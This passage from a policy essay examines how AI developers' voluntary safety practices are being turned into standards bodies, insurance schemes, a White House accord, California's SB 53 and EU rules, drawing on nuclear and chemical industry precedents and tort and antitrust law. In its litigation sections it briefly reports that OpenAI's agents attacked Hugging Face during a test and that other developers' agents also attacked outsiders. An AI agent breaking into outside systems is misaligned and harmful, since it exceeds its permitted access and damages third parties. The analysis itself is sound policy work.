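| Penalty for poor results | Expulsion, which the association never used | Embarrassment, higher premiums and a report to the NRC |
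| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, because of government regulation |

A shared reputation brought both groups together, but it gives each company only a weak reason to be careful. Suppose an accident would cost an industry $10 billion in lost business, spread equally among its members, and one company can spend $50 million to cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The precaution saves the industry $100 million on average, so it is worth taking. But the company that pays for it saves only about $0.6 million in an industry of 160 companies, $3.8 million in one of 26, and $20 million in one of five. Even in the smallest industry, the company is better off skipping the precaution unless somebody penalises it for doing so.

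Two industries are too few to show which of INPO's advantages mattered most, though events within each give some clues. Responsible Care's audits let outsiders see more of what members did but had little effect on accidents. At Peach Bottom, INPO knew about the problems and plainly disapproved, but more than two years passed before the NRC closed the plant. In the repeated game between two developers, cooperation also needed both prompt detection and a substantial penalty. The oil spill commission cites research that attributes Responsible Care's success to pressure from other executives, but the pollution figures show little success.

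A regulator in the background helps only if it is willing to act. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American watchdog group POGO, reported that at least 62 nuclear plants had not carried out high-priority safety improvements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had declared some of the underlying safety issues resolved as early as 1978.

It also matters whether the organisation that polices an industry lobbies for it. The chemical association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation, whereas INPO may not act as an advocate for nuclear power. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that safety standards written by their own lobby, the American Petroleum Institute, had become so low that almost every company could easily meet them. The commission therefore wanted a separate safety institute for oil. Any similar body for AI, such as the planned Standards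 Authority for Frontier AI, would also have to choose whether to lobby for the industry.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and they share a reputation. In other ways it is closer to the oil industry, where the commission expected companies to resist inspections that might reveal their technology to rivals. Competition law also makes self-policing harder, since it often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

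### Making AI developers insure each other

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that compulsory insurance could overcome some of these obstacles. Developers would have to insure against certain catastrophes, ideally through a mutual like NEIL. If a mutual with five members paid out $2 billion and recovered it from them equally, each would owe $400 million. Each would therefore have a reason to want the mutual to inspect the others, and the mutual could charge careless members more or refuse to cover them.

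Trout does not expect this to happen without a law. American nuclear operators had to share the cost of a major accident from 1975 onwards, but they paid only after an accident, and they did not set up an effective system for policing one another until Three Mile Island. His proposal has several conditions:

- The requirement should apply only to the few developers at the frontier and to named catastrophic risks, so that the insurer concentrates on those.
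- Each policy should cover about $2 billion or more, without the usual exclusions for dangers such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure.
- Developers should not be able to use an insurer that belongs to them alone, which would have little reason to be strict.
- The insurer should have a high rating for financial strength.
- The law should make it clear who is liable, preferably whether or not they were careless.

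The last condition matters because courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. A mutual that insured every developer could reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low. If developers had to pay for any harm their models caused, the mutual could reduce its payouts only by preventing harm.

These risks are hard to price because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and Trout accepts that insurers have done badly with dangers they had not thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argues that an insurer can still require particular precautions without knowing the exact risk, and can base premiums on rough measures such as the scale of a company's operations. That seems reasonable for accidents but less convincing for deliberate misuse, which Trout acknowledges is harder for insurers to prevent.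 No insurer could pay for the worst outcomes that safety researchers fear.

I think rivalry is a bigger problem. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do to INPO. But nuclear operators lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants, whereas AI developers would worry about leaks, as they did when they tested each other's models. The mutual could employ only permanent inspectors, but it would lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that make mutuals attractive.

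If developers refused to form a mutual, Trout would have the government require ordinary insurers to cover them jointly, at higher premiums. He considers this second best, but it might suit AI better because the inspectors would not work for a developer's competitors. American Nuclear Insurers, owned by outside investors, already does something similar. It employs its own nuclear engineers and bases premiums partly on inspections. It also insured plant operators against claims from the public before 1979, but this did not prevent that year's accident at Three Mile Island. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals do better, though one accident is weak evidence for either kind of insurer.

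## From practice to formal rules: standards bodies, pledges and laws

By the end of 2026, companies, the White House and legislators had begun turning developers' voluntary practices into written rules. The rules differ most in what happens to a company that ignores them.

### A regulator that the companies would run

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI began with a July 2026 essay by Hassabis, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for an American body to test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, but its power comes from the government. Firms that deal with the public must normally be members, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves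 FINRA's rules.

Under Hassabis's plan, the body would classify a model as frontier-class if it scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks the body chose, regardless of the model's country of origin or whether its weights were public. The developer would hand over the model up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. The body would at first write its tests with developers' help, then later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Submission would be voluntary until the tests proved reliable. After that, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.

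Hassabis wanted developers to keep their existing customs of publishing model cards, guarding against theft and paying for safety research. But his plan would eventually have taken away developers' final say over their own releases, and the body it proposed could have coordinated a slowdown across the industry.

People who seldom agree about regulation liked the idea. Kahn reports in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI and generally opposed rules for technology companies, preferred it to direct government control. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei favoured something stronger, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise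 plan for making the system compulsory.

FINRA's record is mixed. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it isn't neutral, but a year without a case is still hard to explain if FINRA meant to use the power.

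The White House considered a standards body under the SEC, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead anyway. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that they were already in talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly asked companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the Authority would set standards for how developers test models before release and report incidents, and for how outside auditors qualify. The companies had not said how they would enforce these standards.

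Hassabis wanted a body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By September the target was the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In early December the companies had not announced a launch.

Without federal oversight, the Authority could not require developers to join or keep a model off the market, so it would lack the powers that make brokers obey FINRA. The nuclear industry's inspectors at INPO also worked for a private body, but a regulator and an insurer backed them.

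It is also unclear who would join. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is said to have advised Trump against the idea. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Meta's absence would probably do more damage than Cohere's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reserved the right to relax their own limits if a competitor is careless, so a large developer outside the Authority would give its members an ongoing excuse to relax their limits.

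The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published while the federal version was still under consideration, compares a testing body that depends on industry money to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. It recommends separating three jobs: defining "safe," building the shared testing equipment, and running the tests. Companies could pay for the equipment but should not fund whoever writes the definitions. As planned, the Authority would have three developers set the standards for their own models.

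A body with early access to every frontier model would learn much more than today's outside testers, who need each developer's permission, but it would also become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe what each company promised:

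- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems;
- an independent external auditor to judge whether the controls work;
- a committee of the board to review the reports of internal and external auditors.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The board committee goes beyond what most safety frameworks contained. But these commitments don't require a company to publish its results or the auditor's, or to stop at a particular level of danger. The 2024 Seoul pledge included a promise to halt, so the accord is weaker in that respect.

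Trump announced no penalties. He called the accord "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies can police each other only if they can see what the others do. Under the accord, an auditor's report goes to the company's own board, so rivals would learn of a breach from a leak, an accident or a voluntary disclosure. Those routes are slow, and in the repeated game between two developers, a breach discovered that late goes unpunished.

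The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

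These deadlines are more precise than the pledges of 2023. Anyone can check on 1 January whether Meta has named an auditor. Judging whether the auditor is any good will be much harder, because each company chooses its own auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did, and no deadline applies to the auditor's work.

Officials have also written rules that outsiders can't read. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, because Congress was trying to write its own rules without seeing it. A secret standard can influence the few companies that know it, but other developers can't copy it and the public can't complain when a company falls short.

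Meanwhile, companies keep signing new pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the firms that accepted ten Dumfries House Principles in early December, after a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that organises conferences, drafted the principles. Such frequent pledges make it awkward for a company to deny that people expect something of it, but a company that has already signed many gives up little by signing another.

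### What California and Europe require

California came close to a much stricter law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked experts for a more evidence-based approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), summed up its advice as "trust but verify". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law that followed, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as a pared-down successor to SB 1047. Legislators also removed a provision in earlier drafts that would have let the attorney general update the new law's definitions.

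SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and the part outside evaluators played;
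- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

This is close to what the leading developers were already doing. The important addition is a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a company that breaks its own published promises. California also required companies to report to it on models used only internally, which system cards mostly don't cover. But the state set no danger thresholds of its own and did not require outside testing.

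Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the same law with ten principles for governing AI and found that it matched them only partially or vaguely.

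An early dispute showed how hard it can be to hold a company to rules it wrote itself, since the company can also explain afterwards what it meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods.

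AI developers disclose more to officials in the European Union than in California, but less to the public. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks from those models. Most large developers chose to follow a code of practice that independent experts wrote for the European Commission in 2025. A company that follows the code sends its full safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. It needs to publish only a summary, and only where that helps others assess or reduce the risks. The code also calls for outside evaluators to test many models, which California's SB 53 does not. Meta refused to sign the code but is still subject to the Act.

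Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the limit is $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. There is no public record of either authority fining a frontier developer under these rules, and California did not count even the Hugging Face break-in as a reportable incident.

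| Rule | Kept from existing practice | Added | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority, as planned | Tests before release, incident reports, outside evaluators | Common standards, certified auditors | Federal oversight |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside review | Board committees, deadlines | Publication, limits that stop a release, penalties |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, system cards | Legal duty to keep published promises, reports on internal models | Compulsory outside tests, thresholds set by the state |
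| EU code and AI Act | Safety frameworks, model reports, outside evaluators | Full reports to officials, large fines | Full publication |

In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues reviewed California's approach for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. They see SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma for legislators: acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The law requires companies to produce evidence about risks, which legislators can use to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

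Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. More than a year after the law passed, they were still discussing which companies it should cover and how detailed a safety framework should be. So the state still relies more on what companies tell it than on its own checks. People who understand these questions also move between the companies and their overseers. Of the report's contributors, one now works for Anthropic, one for OpenAI and one for the California office that receives the incident reports.

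### The tugboats without radios

Courts can turn an industry's customs into something close to law without legislation. In most American negligence cases, judges and juries must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and they look at what others in the same business do. A developer that released a frontier model without testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons would have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care when its main competitors all run such tests.

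But courts can hold a company liable even when it has followed its industry's custom. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed storm warnings that had led other tugs to take shelter. Hardly any company supplied its tugs with radios at the time, but in 1932 the appeals judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

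In a 1947 case, Hand gave a formula under which omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a developer could seal off its hacking tests properly for $2 million, cutting the chance of a $100 million break-in by five percentage points. The precaution would prevent $5 million of harm on average, so a court could find the developer careless for omitting it even if every other developer had done the same.

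The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in 1992 that courts should usually accept custom as the standard when the victim had a contract with the defendant, because both sides then had a say in how much safety to pay for. Customers who don't like a model's safeguards can choose another model, but strangers have no such choice, and an industry has less reason to develop careful customs for their benefit. Hugging Face was in the position of a stranger when a test led OpenAI's agents to attack it.

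On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over that attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Duball describes an earlier class action in which private plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law against computer intrusion and argue that it can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own.

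If the state's case depends on reasonable care, both sides can appeal to industry custom. OpenAI could point out that Anthropic, Google, Meta and a British government institute all had agents that attacked outsiders during tests. That would help OpenAI only a little under Hand's reasoning, because the whole industry may have been careless. The state could look for developers or evaluators that had sealed their tests better, and for internal warnings at OpenAI. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that the company had ignored employees' security concerns months before the attack.

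Lawsuits of this kind penalize companies for neglecting practices that would otherwise be voluntary, but they also change what companies want those practices to be. When one developer adopts an expensive new precaution, its rivals look careless by comparison. That is good for safety, but in an industry of five or six companies, rivals who foresee it might quietly prefer that nobody adopt the precaution first.

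### Who learns, and who gets shut out

Supporters of voluntary standards, which lawyers often call soft law, argue that legislators can't keep up with AI. Congress provides some evidence for this. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposals of a House task force on AI, whose report was less than two years old. Hassabis wanted his standards body to revise its tests about every three months. If a statute named particular benchmarks, developers would soon be testing for dangers that no longer matter, and legislators might take years to amend it.

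But companies can also easily loosen such flexible rules, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their safety frameworks. A legislature could keep most of the speed by setting the duty in law and letting an expert agency update the details, as aviation regulators do. Speed is therefore a good reason to keep test procedures out of statutes, but not to let the companies being tested control them.

Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but thinks the dispute is over who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect. Fixed costs are a heavier burden for small companies. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion, but 10% from one that earns $200 million. California avoided most of this problem with its revenue threshold, and Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. But whoever chooses the benchmarks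 decides where the frontier begins, and the leading companies could also favour rules that suit their own way of working. For example, a company that runs its model on its own computers can easily meet a duty to repair flaws after release, while one that has published the weights would find it nearly impossible.

Established companies have abused safety standards before. In 1980 a private American association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in its model building code, which many states and cities adopted as law. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel pipe makers had followed the association's rules and argued that plastic pipe gave off toxic fumes in a fire. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them, Allied Tube. Standards bodies can guard against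 this by limiting how many votes an industry has, but nobody has yet said how voting in the Standards Authority would work.

Other critics think the companies would be too lenient with themselves, even if more of them joined. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of the developers' decisions. A standard strict enough to satisfy Pascal would probably be harder for Cohere to meet, so a government that wanted to answer both his objection and Gomez's would have to write strict rules and help smaller companies pay for compliance.

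### Can competitors agree to be careful?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and this can include agreements about safety. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

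The subscribers have to show that an agreement existed. Executives who say the same thing in public may hold the same opinion, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that parallel behaviour is not enough by itself. But the three largest defendants were also meeting privately about a standards body, which gives the subscribers something to investigate.

If the companies had agreed to slow down, a safety motive might not have protected them under antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the society could not defend its ban by saying that competition itself was harmful. An agreement to pause training looks much like the engineers' rule. Sharing test methods carries far less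 legal risk, since the companies would still compete on speed, price and quality.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. The argument for a waiver is that no company can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors, so only an agreement can get them all to slow down. Successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their losses, so lawyers may advise a company to avoid even lawful conversations.

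The main argument against an exemption is that it is hard to confine. Competitors who are allowed to discuss when to release a dangerous model will learn a lot about each other's products and plans, and could use the same meetings to divide up customers or keep out a newcomer. A business group consulted antitrust experts for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

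Both approaches have precedents. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies announced that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking the law. The next year Congress went further and wrote a limited exemption into a statute. The difference matters here because guidance only reflects the agencies' views and does not stop private plaintiffs, like those who brought the September case, from suing.

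Federal supervision would also have reduced a standards body's antitrust risk. Courts have exempted some conduct from antitrust law when the SEC closely supervises it, because securities and antitrust rules could otherwise conflict. When the administration dropped its draft order, the Standards Authority lost much of its claim to that protection, as well as its power to compel compliance. The three companies may now have to keep its rules mild or optional, partly to avoid looking like the cartel that Gomez described.

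### A minimum or a maximum

Legislators who write a custom into law usually mean to set a minimum, and SB 53 works like one in some ways. A developer whose model meets the legal definition can no longer skip the system card by calling the release experimental. The leading companies still do things that California law does not require, such as giving METR's staff nearly the same access as employees.

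The law is stricter about requiring companies to publish a framework than about what the framework must promise. Since a developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to make it vaguer. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, although it gave competition as the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate documents for legal compliance, so they can be cautious in those and more ambitious in their voluntary policies. The voluntary policies then still depend on outsiders expecting the companies to keep them.

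A small penalty can also weaken the expectation it was meant to support. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After six of the centres introduced a small fine, the number of late parents there roughly doubled, apparently because parents no longer felt they were imposing on the teachers and saw the fine as a charge for extra time. Lateness stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. A $1 million penalty is small for a company racing to launch a model. Unlike a late parent, though, an AI developer that broke the law would also damage its public reputation.

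A law's minimum requirements become a maximum mainly when the law stops other governments from requiring more. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Some members of Congress have tried to stop the states from regulating AI, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote its critique of SB 53 to argue against making the law the national standard. If Congress made SB 53 the national standard and overrode stricter state laws, New York could no longer require more than California does.

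Formal rules could also weaken lawsuits. Complying with a safety law doesn't normally protect an American company from a negligence claim, because courts treat the law as a minimum standard of care. Legislators can change this. An early version of a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against some injury claims. Under such a rule, a company that had passed last year's tests could not lose a case like the *T.J. Hooper*, even if a cheap new precaution would have prevented the harm.
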